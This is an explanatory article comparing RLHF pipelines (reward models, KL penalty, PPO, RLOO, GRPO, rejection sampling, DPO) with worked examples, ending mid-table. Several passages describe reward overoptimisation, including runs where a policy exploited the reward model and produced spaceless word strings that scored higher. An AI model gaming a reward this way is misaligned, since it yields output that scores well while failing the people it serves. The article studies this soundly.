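# How published RLHF pipelines for language models differ in data, exploration and optimiser

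## The stages of a preference-tuning pipeline and the three choices compared

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and developers use many such judgements to make the preferred kind of response more probable. Researchers first used the technique on simulated robots and Atari games. A group at OpenAI applied it to text in 2019, starting with summaries and short passages in a chosen style. By the time ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it was the accepted way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces RLHF's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning.

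Published pipelines have much the same stages. They differ in the data they start from, the responses they compare, and the method they use to improve the model from those judgements.

### From a pretrained model to a set of comparisons

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. A model with only this training may continue a question with more questions, because questions often follow one another on web pages. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call this objective misaligned because predicting a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They built InstructGPT from OpenAI's GPT-3, and later pipelines are variations on theirs.

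The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote the responses they wanted to see for about 13,000 prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to reproduce those responses token by token. Prompts paired with responses to imitate are called demonstration data. The trained model is the first policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

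*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out a weakness of imitation. The SFT loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a slightly odd choice of synonym, because each is a token that differs from the demonstration. People can easily tell the two apart, and they also find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

In the next stage, the developers draw several responses to each prompt. A model picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repeated runs on one prompt give different texts. A setting called temperature makes the choice more or less random. Labellers then compare the responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as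 useful on synthetic tasks. Their labellers picked the best of four responses. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine, because a ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is six pairs from four responses and 36 from nine.

Each pair has a chosen and a rejected response, where "chosen" means only that the labeller preferred it to the other. Lambert notes that the model can still learn from the label when both responses are wrong or both are right.

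### The reward model and its loss

Paying people to judge every response a model produces during training is impractical, so developers train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. They usually start from the SFT model and replace its final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with a small layer that outputs a single number.

The labels are preferences and the output is a score, so training needs a rule that connects them. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. In the derivation that Lambert gives, every item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives

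P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The reward model's loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that the person actually chose:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the label has a probability of σ(1.0), or about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller had picked the other response, the same scores would have given that label a probability of about 0.27 and a loss of about 1.31. Training corrects the score difference in proportion to the error, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so labels that the model gave a low probability change it most.

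The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2, so a score has no absolute meaning until someone fixes a zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

The model also assumes that one number per response can account for people's choices. If a labeller prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits, since r_A would have to be greater than itself. *Lecture 8*, on the website of Lambert's book, lists such circular preferences among the ways real judgements break the assumption, along with preferences that drift during labelling or depend on how the question is framed. Labellers also differ from one another, but a standard reward model is trained as if all the labels came from a single, somewhat noisy judge. The labellers who produced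 InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

### Optimising the reward

Once the developers have a reward model, they train the policy to produce responses that score highly. The set-up is simpler than in most reinforcement learning. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the whole response, and the episode ends.

Maximising the score alone goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it trained on. A policy under enough pressure reaches text outside that range, where the score keeps rising while quality as people judge it stalls or falls. This is overoptimisation. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint:

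maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ).

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response that the policy π generates, and E[ r(x, y) ] is the average score of such responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the reference model, π_ref. The constant β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Lambert describes a large β as keeping the model near its starting point and a small one as giving the optimiser more freedom to increase reward.

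For a single response, the deduction is β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). If the policy is four times as likely as the reference model to write a response, and β is 0.1, the deduction is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. A score of 1.2 then counts as 1.06. If the policy is less likely than the reference model to write a response, the deduction is negative, which raises the score slightly.

Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on and, through the bonus, encourages exploration by deterring the policy from settling on one stock response. In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only style.

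After scores fell on some public language benchmarks, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text. Most accounts of the objective omit this term.

Developers can then repeat the process by sampling from the improved policy, collecting new comparisons, retraining the reward model and optimising the policy again. InstructGPT's developers describe this loop, though most of their comparisons came from SFT models and some from later policies.

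### Initial data, exploration and optimiser

Initial data means the demonstrations, prompts and comparisons that exist before a pipeline samples anything of its own. It includes prompts because they determine what the model is trained on. Prompts can take work to collect. For InstructGPT, labellers had to write the first ones because customers rarely sent instruction-like prompts to the original GPT-3. Real ones came later, from customers using an early instruction-following model. Comparisons count as initial data when the developer takes them ready-made, for example from one of the public HelpSteer preference sets that NVIDIA released. In that case, whoever built the set, rather than the developer, has chosen which responses to compare.

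Exploration covers which models write the responses to be compared or scored, how many they write per prompt, at what temperature, and how some of those responses are selected. Ziegler and colleagues' basic procedure drew all four candidates from one model. Stiennon and colleagues mixed summaries from the current policy, the initial policy and various baselines with summaries written by the posts' own authors. A developer can also select pairs by how informative their labels would be. Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with Lambert's book, treats this as a problem of experimental design. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison grows with how much the two responses differ in the features the reward model uses, and with p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. That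 product is 0.25 for an even contest, about 0.20 when p is 0.73, as in the worked example, and below 0.05 when one response wins 95% of the time, so labelling near-certain pairs mostly wastes money.

The policy also explores during reward optimisation, by sampling responses for the reward model to score. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation runs, people supplied about 60,000 labels, while the policy generated some two million responses. This sampling can find responses that the reward model already rates highly, but it cannot reveal the reward model's mistakes, because people don't judge the new responses. Exploring while collecting comparisons can reveal those mistakes, since a labeller may reject the response that scored best.

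The optimiser uses the scores or pairs to update the policy. Four optimisers appear repeatedly in published pipelines. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning method with a learned value model and clipped updates. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning runs SFT on the highest-scoring of several samples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs with a classification loss and no separate reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores each response against others for the same prompt.

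These choices are hard to vary one at a time. PPO generates new responses throughout training, whereas basic DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. Replacing PPO with DPO therefore usually changes the optimiser and also removes exploration during optimisation, so a difference between the final models could come from either change.

### On-policy data and repeated collection

In reinforcement learning, responses used for an update are on-policy only if the latest version of the policy generated them. Responses from an older checkpoint or another model are off-policy. Lambert observes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for responses from the same family of models, which can include a pair sampled from last month's checkpoint.

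The distinction matters because the policy changes during training. Comparisons between outputs of the SFT model are on-policy when optimisation begins but become less so with every update, until the reward model is scoring text unlike anything in its training data. One remedy is iterated collection, which repeatedly samples from the latest policy, labels the outputs and retrains. Training on one fixed dataset is cheaper and much simpler to organise.

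Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline data collection. In the online condition, labellers kept judging samples from the policy as it changed, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times after its first training. In the offline condition, labellers judged only text from the original model. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the online policy to the offline one 71% of the time. Online collection brought no gain on the two style tasks, where labellers split 50 to 50 on one and 48 to 52 on the other. The researchers suggest that style tasks may need very little data. The summarisation result deserves some caution because they did not estimate how much results vary between training runs, and they agreed with the hired labellers on the best of four summaries only 46% of the time, against 25% by chance.

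The meanings of "online" and "offline" vary between papers. Stiennon and colleagues call their procedure offline, but they too collected data iteratively, only in larger batches. They alternated between sending out comparisons and retraining on everything collected so far.

### Human labels and model labels

Many recent pipelines called RLHF take some or all of their labels from models. A language model reads the two responses and picks one, and the rest of the pipeline, including the Bradley–Terry loss, stays the same. Some researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Cost is an obvious motive. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000, with delivery over several weeks, and reports that many teams new to the method use no human data. It is unknown how the developers of the latest leading models divide the work between people and models.

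Some pairs need no judge of either kind. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a correct solution can serve as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. A developer can also replace the learned preference model with a verifiable reward, which is based on checking the answer directly.

The source of the labels determines what the scores measure. Ouyang and colleagues state that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. A pipeline that uses a model as judge reflects that model's preferences, which are known to resemble people's only to the extent that somebody has checked.

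### Reports, experiments and theorems

A developer's report can show that a pipeline, with that developer's data and computing power, produced a model with the measured qualities. It seldom shows which choice was responsible, because data, exploration and optimiser tend to change together from one model to the next, and the developers of the most complex models have not published their full methods. A controlled experiment changes one choice and holds the rest fixed, so it can attribute a difference to that choice, at least for the model size, task and judge involved. A theorem holds wherever its assumptions do. Liu and colleagues, for instance, cite a proof that the PPO objective and DPO lead to the same optimal policy if people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Because the proof concerns only the optimal policy, it does not rank the two methods when comparisons are few or when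 training stops before reaching that policy.

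## How the reward-optimisation methods work

PPO and DPO can have the same optimal policy but change a model in quite different ways during training. These differences determine what data a pipeline needs and how much compute it uses. To illustrate each method, this section uses an example in which a model has written four responses, A, B, C and D, to one prompt, and a reward model has scored them 2, 1, 0 and −1.

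Each training method turns scores or labels like these into coefficients. The gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that response y becomes more probable. A positive coefficient raises the response's probability, a negative one lowers it, and a larger one does so more strongly. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced GRPO, writes SFT, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, DPO, PPO and GRPO in one common form:

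update = average over responses of [ coefficient × ∇ log π(y|x) ].

The methods differ in where the responses come from, what scores them, and how the score becomes a coefficient. SFT is the simplest case, since every demonstration gets a coefficient of 1.

### REINFORCE and the baseline

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, uses the reward itself as the coefficient on ∇ log π(y|x). The policy's average reward on a prompt x is the sum of π(y|x) · r(x, y) over all possible responses y. Its gradient is the sum of ∇π(y|x) · r(x, y). Because ∇π = π · ∇ log π, this equals the average of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x) over responses drawn from π. A developer can estimate that average from a few sampled responses, since summing over every possible response is impossible in practice. The estimate is valid only for samples from the current policy, so in its pure form REINFORCE needs new samples for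 every update.

The KL penalty fits into the same formula. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, derive the coefficient for the penalised objective as r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), the reward minus the deduction for that response. The example leaves out the deduction because it is zero at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical.

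Plain REINFORCE gives the four responses coefficients of 2, 1, 0 and −1. These depend on the zero point of the reward scale, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not fix. If the reward model had added 10 to every score, the coefficients would be 12, 11, 10 and 9. An update on these samples would push up the probabilities of all four responses, including D, and the differences between them would emerge only over a very large number of samples.

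To reduce noise in the updates, these methods usually subtract a baseline from the reward, a number that does not depend on which response the policy wrote. Probabilities sum to 1, so ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Subtracting a baseline therefore leaves the average update unchanged, and a good baseline makes the updates less noisy. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a response did than expected. PPO trains an extra network to estimate the baseline, while RLOO and GRPO compute it from the rewards of several responses to the same prompt.

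### PPO

PPO was first used on simulated robots and Atari games. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a way to take several update steps on each batch of samples, where standard policy-gradient methods took one. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's 2020 pipeline for training language models to summarise, with open code, and documents more than 20 of its details. The settings used in that reproduction show what one PPO cycle involves.

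The cycle starts when the current policy samples a batch of 512 responses at a temperature of 0.7. The program stores the probability the policy gave to each token. The policy at this point is called π_old.

Next come the rewards. PPO treats each token as a separate action, so it needs a reward for each one. Every token receives its own share of the KL penalty,

−β · log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ),

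where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. The last token also receives the reward model's score. In one summary that Huang and colleagues print, the end-of-text token has a score of 4.5 and all the other tokens have only small penalties. Their reward model learned to score responses at that end token alone, so its output elsewhere means little. They therefore give a fixed reward of −1 to any response that never reaches the end token, which also encourages the policy to finish within the length limit.

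The value model supplies the baseline. It takes the prompt and the tokens so far, which together form the state s_t, and predicts V(s_t), the total reward still to come. Huang and colleagues start it from a copy of the reward model and train it alongside the policy to minimise the squared error of its predictions. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the score is usually given only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token.

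PPO then combines rewards and predictions into an advantage for each token:

δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ) · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

The constant γ discounts later rewards, and Huang and colleagues set it to 1, so there is no discount. The constant λ controls how much the estimate relies on the value model. With γ at 1 and λ at 0, the estimate is the next reward plus the value model's next prediction, minus V(s_t). With λ also at 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the total reward that followed minus V(s_t). Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.95.

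If each response in the example counts as one action and the value model predicts 0.5 for the prompt, the advantages of A, B, C and D are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Adding 10 to every score would not change the advantages once the value model had learned to predict 10.5. Many implementations, including that of Huang and colleagues, then shift and rescale the advantages to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This is done over a batch with many prompts, so a response with an unusually high reward still gets a larger coefficient than the others.

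The last step is the update, which Huang and colleagues repeat four times on each batch. After the first update the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the responses, and PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ = π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t). It maximises the average of

min( ρ · Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â ),

where "clip" holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, the objective for response A rises until A is 1.2 times as probable as it was at sampling. There it reaches 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 and goes flat, so this batch stops pushing A upwards. For D, with an advantage of −1.5, the push downwards stops at a ratio of 0.8. If updates on other responses have instead made D more probable, say by a ratio of 1.3, the minimum picks the unclipped value of −1.95 and the gradient still pushes D down. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to go too far in the intended direction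 and keeps the correction when the policy has moved the wrong way.

Schulman and colleagues tested how much clipping matters on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Taking several update steps per batch with no clipping or penalty gave an average score of −0.39, worse than the random policy. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and versions with a KL penalty instead averaged 0.62 to 0.74. Those policies were small networks trained from scratch, while a pretrained language model is a much better starting point. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that PPO is therefore needlessly complicated for RLHF.

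Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how much the policy changes. Clipping limits change from a recent snapshot of the policy, which is replaced with every batch, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty measures the total distance from the frozen reference model, but it can fail if β is too small to stop the policy exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, the policy reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and a higher penalised reward than in the other runs. But its summaries had become strings of words without spaces, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred them to the human-written references less than 20% of the time.

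### RLOO and GRPO

A developer who samples several responses to one prompt can estimate the expected reward from their average, with no value model. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the average of the other responses as each response's baseline. *Aligning to What?* (2025) gives the update for k responses as

(1/k) · Σ_i [ R_i − (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} R_j ] · ∇ log π(y_i|x),

where R is the reward after the KL deduction. The method treats a whole response as a single action. For A, the other three rewards average zero, so its coefficient is 2. For B, the others average one third, which leaves 0.67. C gets −0.67 and D gets −2.

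A response's baseline is independent of that response only if it excludes the response's own reward. Including it has a modest effect with four responses, since subtracting the average of all four would give 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which are three quarters of the RLOO values. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the leave-one-out estimate of the advantage is unbiased.

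GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

Â_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

The example's rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.12, so the advantages are roughly 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. In the basic version of GRPO, every token of a response gets that response's advantage, and GRPO applies PPO's clipped ratio. *DeepSeekMath* computes the ratio for each token and averages over the response's length, while the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) writes the objective with one ratio for the whole response.

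Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01 produce the same four advantages as 2, 1, 0 and −1, although the smaller gaps may be just noise in the reward model. When one response in four is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all the responses score the same, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes no reward signal. This happens often with verifiable rewards when a problem is far too hard or too easy.

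Lambert observes that GRPO pipelines often draw far more samples per prompt than PPO pipelines because GRPO computes the advantage entirely by comparing samples within the group. DeepSeek drew 64 for each mathematics question. It also made only one update per batch of samples, so the policy was still identical to π_old when it computed the gradient. The ratio was therefore 1 and the clip never took effect.

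GRPO also handles the KL penalty differently. PPO and RLOO deduct it from the reward, whereas *DeepSeekMath* puts it directly into the loss, using for each token the estimate

π_ref/π − log( π_ref/π ) − 1.

If the policy is four times as likely as the reference model to write a token, GRPO's estimate is 0.25 + 1.39 − 1, or about 0.64. If it is a quarter as likely, the estimate is 4 − 1.39 − 1, or about 1.61. The simple log-ratio would be 1.39 in the first case and −1.39 in the second. Both estimates have the same average over the policy's own samples, but GRPO's is never negative. Some recent work drops the term, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does when it trains a model on mathematics with a rule-based checker.

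GRPO never uses a value model, but descriptions of it sometimes confuse the value model with the reward model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* presents GRPO as a method that needs no estimated reward model, which is true of pipelines that check answers directly, but DeepSeek's original runs used a trained reward model. According to *DeepSeekMath*, group baselines suit reward models in particular because a reward model learns from comparisons between responses to one prompt, and GRPO uses its scores in the same relative way.

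DeepSeek tried two extensions. In one, a process reward model scores every reasoning step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. A solution that goes wrong halfway can then receive credit for its sound beginning. In the other, DeepSeek repeats the whole procedure in rounds. Each time, it builds new training data for the reward model from the latest policy's samples, continues training the reward model with 10% of the earlier data mixed in, and makes the latest policy the new reference model.

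### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and best-of-n sampling

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning needs no reinforcement-learning machinery. In the four stages that Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, sets out, the developer selects prompts and a reward model, generates several responses per prompt, scores them all, and runs SFT on the best. If y* is the highest-scoring of K samples, the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on that response:

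loss = −log π(y*|x), where y* is the y_j with the highest r(x, y_j).

In the example y* is A, so the coefficients are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the loss includes only A. Training raises A's probability. D may become less probable as a result, because probabilities sum to 1, but no term in the loss specifically lowers D's probability. If A and D share a mistake, the update makes that mistake more likely. The size of the reward does not matter either, so A would receive the same coefficient if it had scored 1.01 or 50.

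Lambert gives typical settings of 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0. Fewer responses make the selection noisy, and a low temperature makes the responses too similar for selection to help much.

The developer must also choose between keeping the best response to each prompt and keeping the best responses overall. Selecting per prompt keeps every prompt in the training set, while selecting overall favours prompts whose responses score high. Suppose a second, harder prompt has responses that score −1, −2, −3 and −4. Selecting per prompt keeps the responses scoring 2 and −1, while selecting the top two overall keeps those scoring 2 and 1 and drops the harder prompt. Selecting overall also has a weak theoretical basis, because preference labels only compare responses to the same prompt, so the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine how scores on one prompt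 relate to scores on another.

When correctness can be checked, methods usually keep every correct response and give each a coefficient of 1. Basic rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples all its responses from the SFT model before training begins. *DeepSeekMath* also describes an online version that samples from the policy as it changes. According to Wang and colleagues, online sampling lets the policy explore beyond the SFT model's range, which helps most late in training, when the two models differ substantially.

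Best-of-n sampling uses the same generate-and-score procedure but omits the fine-tuning. For each prompt, the model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score, which in the example is A. The model's parameters don't change, so the next prompt requires another n responses and n scores. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning generates the extra responses only during training and aims to make the model write something like A at the first attempt.

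### DPO

PPO, RLOO and GRPO start with a reward and search for a policy that does well on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) instead starts with the formula for the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective and uses it to rewrite the reward in terms of the policy.

For one prompt, the objective is to maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's responses. Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of

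log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β.

Since r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), the expression equals log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) ] ). The quantity in square brackets is not a probability distribution, because over all responses it adds up to some number other than 1. Call that sum Z(x), and define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The average to be minimised is now KL( π ‖ π* ) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π*, which is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

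Suppose A, B, C and D are the only possible responses and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.25. With β = 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With β = 0.1, it gives A more than 0.9999.

For real text nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. The next step removes it. Solving the formula for the reward gives

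r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so the term β · log Z(x), which is the same for both responses, cancels. Putting the policy under training, π, in the place of π* gives the DPO loss for a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r:

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − β · log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) ).

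The DPO loss is the reward model's loss from the previous section with β · log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call this replacement an implicit reward. They also prove that it can express any preferences a Bradley–Terry reward model could, provided the reference model gives every response nonzero probability.

A gradient step on the loss raises log π(y_c|x) and lowers log π(y_r|x), weighting both by the same coefficient, β · σ( r̂_r − r̂_c ), where r̂_c and r̂_r are the implicit rewards of the chosen and the rejected response. As in reward-model training, the coefficient is largest for the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

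Suppose a developer uses A and D as the pair, with A chosen. B and C are not used. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero. With β at 0.1, A's coefficient is 0.1 × σ(0) = 0.05 and D's is −0.05. Once the policy has doubled A's probability and halved D's, the difference in implicit reward is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and both coefficients have shrunk in magnitude to about 0.047.

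This calculation uses only which response won, not the scores of 2 and −1, so DPO would treat the pair A and B in exactly the same way. The labels can still carry information about the size of a gap. If many people judge pairs like A and D, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that about 95% will choose A, against 73% for A over B, and the share of dissenting labels limits how far DPO separates the two responses in a pair. That information is lost when a reward model labels each pair by picking the higher score, because there are then no dissenting labels.

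The loss also constrains only how the two responses' probabilities change relative to each other. If A's probability halves while D's falls to an eighth, the loss is the same as if A's had doubled and D's had halved. The probability lost by A and D goes to other responses, which nobody has compared. When Huang and colleagues trained DPO on the summarisation comparisons, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses did both generally fall. They also tested how well DPO's implicit reward predicted held-out human labels, compared with an ordinary reward model that saw the same comparisons in the same order. DPO was less accurate at all three model sizes and across four random seeds. They suspect that an ordinary reward model can easily change a score through its final layer, whereas DPO must shift the probabilities of many tokens.

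In Rafailov and colleagues' outline, the reference model generates the response pairs. Public datasets often contain responses from other models, in which case they first run SFT on the chosen responses and use the resulting model as the reference. This brings the reference closer to the data, but the pairs still include no responses from the policy during training.

### DPO on newly sampled pairs

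Rejection sampling is easy to combine with DPO. A developer samples several responses from the current model and scores them, as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but uses the highest-scoring as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. In the example, these are A and D. Unlike fine-tuning on A alone, this uses the same four samples to also make D less likely, but it requires one more comparison with the reference model.

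Choosing the extremes also makes the label more reliable. A pair like A and B may teach a finer distinction, but even with well-calibrated scores, more than a quarter of the labels for such pairs would contradict a person's choice, compared with about one in twenty for pairs like A and D.

DPO is still offline if developers sample and label response pairs from their model once, then train on that fixed set. In iterative DPO, they sample and label new pairs from the updated model after each round of training. In online DPO, the current policy generates two or more responses for every batch, a reward model or judge labels them immediately, and the DPO loss updates the policy. Wang and colleagues classify iterative DPO and PPO-based RLHF as on-policy methods and ordinary DPO as offline.

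The change addresses a weakness of the fixed dataset. If training on A and D has moved probability to a fifth response that nobody has compared, the next round is likely to sample it, and a poor score will make it a rejected response. The developer again has to generate and score responses, which DPO had avoided, but still does not need a value model. The developer must also choose whether to keep the reference model fixed or update it each round. If it is updated, the penalty limits only the change within a round, and the total drift can keep growing.

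### Coefficients, memory and generation compared

The table compares the methods on the four responses. It gives PPO's coefficients before any rescaling over the batch, and DPO's for the first update on A and D.

| Method | Coefficients for A, B, C, D | Responses sampled during training | Models in use during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 2, 1, 0, −1 | New ones for every update | Policy, reference, reward |
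| PPO | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | New batches, each reused for a few updates | Policy, reference, reward, value |
| RLOO | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 | New ones, at least two per prompt | Policy, reference, reward |
| GRPO | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | New ones, often dozens per prompt | Policy, reference, reward |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 1, 0, 0, 0 | None after the initial batch | Policy |
| DPO | 0.5β, 0, 0, −0.5β | None | Policy, reference |
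| Online DPO | 0.5β, 0, 0, −0.5β | New ones, at least two per prompt | Policy, reference, reward or judge |

The methods differ further if A scores 5 instead of 2. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and DPO would behave as before. With the value estimate still at 0.5, PPO would raise A's advantage to 4.5 and leave the other three unchanged. RLOO would give 5, −0.33, −1.67 and −3, and GRPO would give about 1.65, −0.11, −0.55 and −0.99. Under both, B's coefficient turns negative although its score has not changed, because A's higher score raises the average that B is compared with. This is useful if A really is outstanding. If the reward model has scored A wrongly, RLOO and PPO pass on the full size of the error and GRPO compresses it. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and DPO use only the ranking, so they are unaffected as long as A would have ranked first anyway.

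PPO needs the most memory because it uses a value model as well as the policy, reward and reference models. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so four models of that size take about 56 gigabytes before training. Trained models need much more memory than frozen ones because the Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for every parameter it trains. PPO trains both the policy and the value model, so removing the value model saves more than a quarter of the total. *Aligning to What?* says RLOO needs two fewer models than PPO, but by Wang and colleagues' count of four, it needs only one fewer. For their 6.9-billion-parameter runs, Huang and colleagues had to move the reference and reward models from GPU memory to the computer's main memory.

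GRPO and DPO can run with even fewer models in memory. GRPO needs no reward model if a rule-based checker scores the responses, and no reference model if there is no KL term. A DPO developer can compute the reference model's probabilities once for the whole dataset and store them, so that only the policy stays in memory during training.

Generating responses often takes longer than training on them, because a model must write a response one token at a time but can process a finished one in a single pass. Huang and colleagues' PPO runs each generated a million summaries, using each of about 117,000 Reddit posts eight or nine times. Their DPO runs made one pass over about 93,000 existing comparisons and generated no new responses. One pass over DeepSeek's roughly 144,000 questions, with 64 samples per question, requires about 9.2 million responses. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can also need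 millions, since 100,000 prompts with 30 samples each make three million. However, it can generate them all in advance on whatever hardware is available, while PPO and GRPO have to alternate between generating and updating. The developers of Llama 2, Meta's open model family of 2023, described this as a difference between breadth and depth, because rejection sampling tries many responses from one version of the model, while PPO tries a few from each of many successive versions.

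Methods with more components have more settings. Huang and colleagues' PPO configuration lists the learning rate, batch size, β, γ, λ, passes per batch, separate clipping ranges for the policy and the value model, the weight of the value loss, and the sampling temperature. Their DPO configuration has the learning rate, batch size, number of passes and β, which they set to 0.05 for both methods. GRPO drops λ and the value-model settings but adds the group size. RLOO needs the number of samples and β, and *Back to Basics* reports that it is less sensitive to β and to noisy rewards than RAFT, a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The main choices in rejection sampling are the number of samples, the temperature and the selection rule. Lambert says there has been no fully open reproduction of the method, and he suspects that the difficulty lies in training the reward model.

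## Developers' reports from 2019 to 2022: human comparisons, PPO and best-of-n

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published five reports on preference tuning, starting with short summaries and ending with general-purpose assistants. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise, as did Stiennon and colleagues. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on requests from OpenAI's customers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's dialogue assistant.

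All five teams used human labels and PPO. They differed more in what the model had learned before the first comparison and which responses people compared. The last column of the table lists the main things each team varied.

| Report | Initial data | Responses compared | Optimiser | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2, with or without SFT on human-written summaries | Up to 60,000 labels per summarisation task, each picking the best of four samples | PPO | Online or offline labels, number of labels, SFT |
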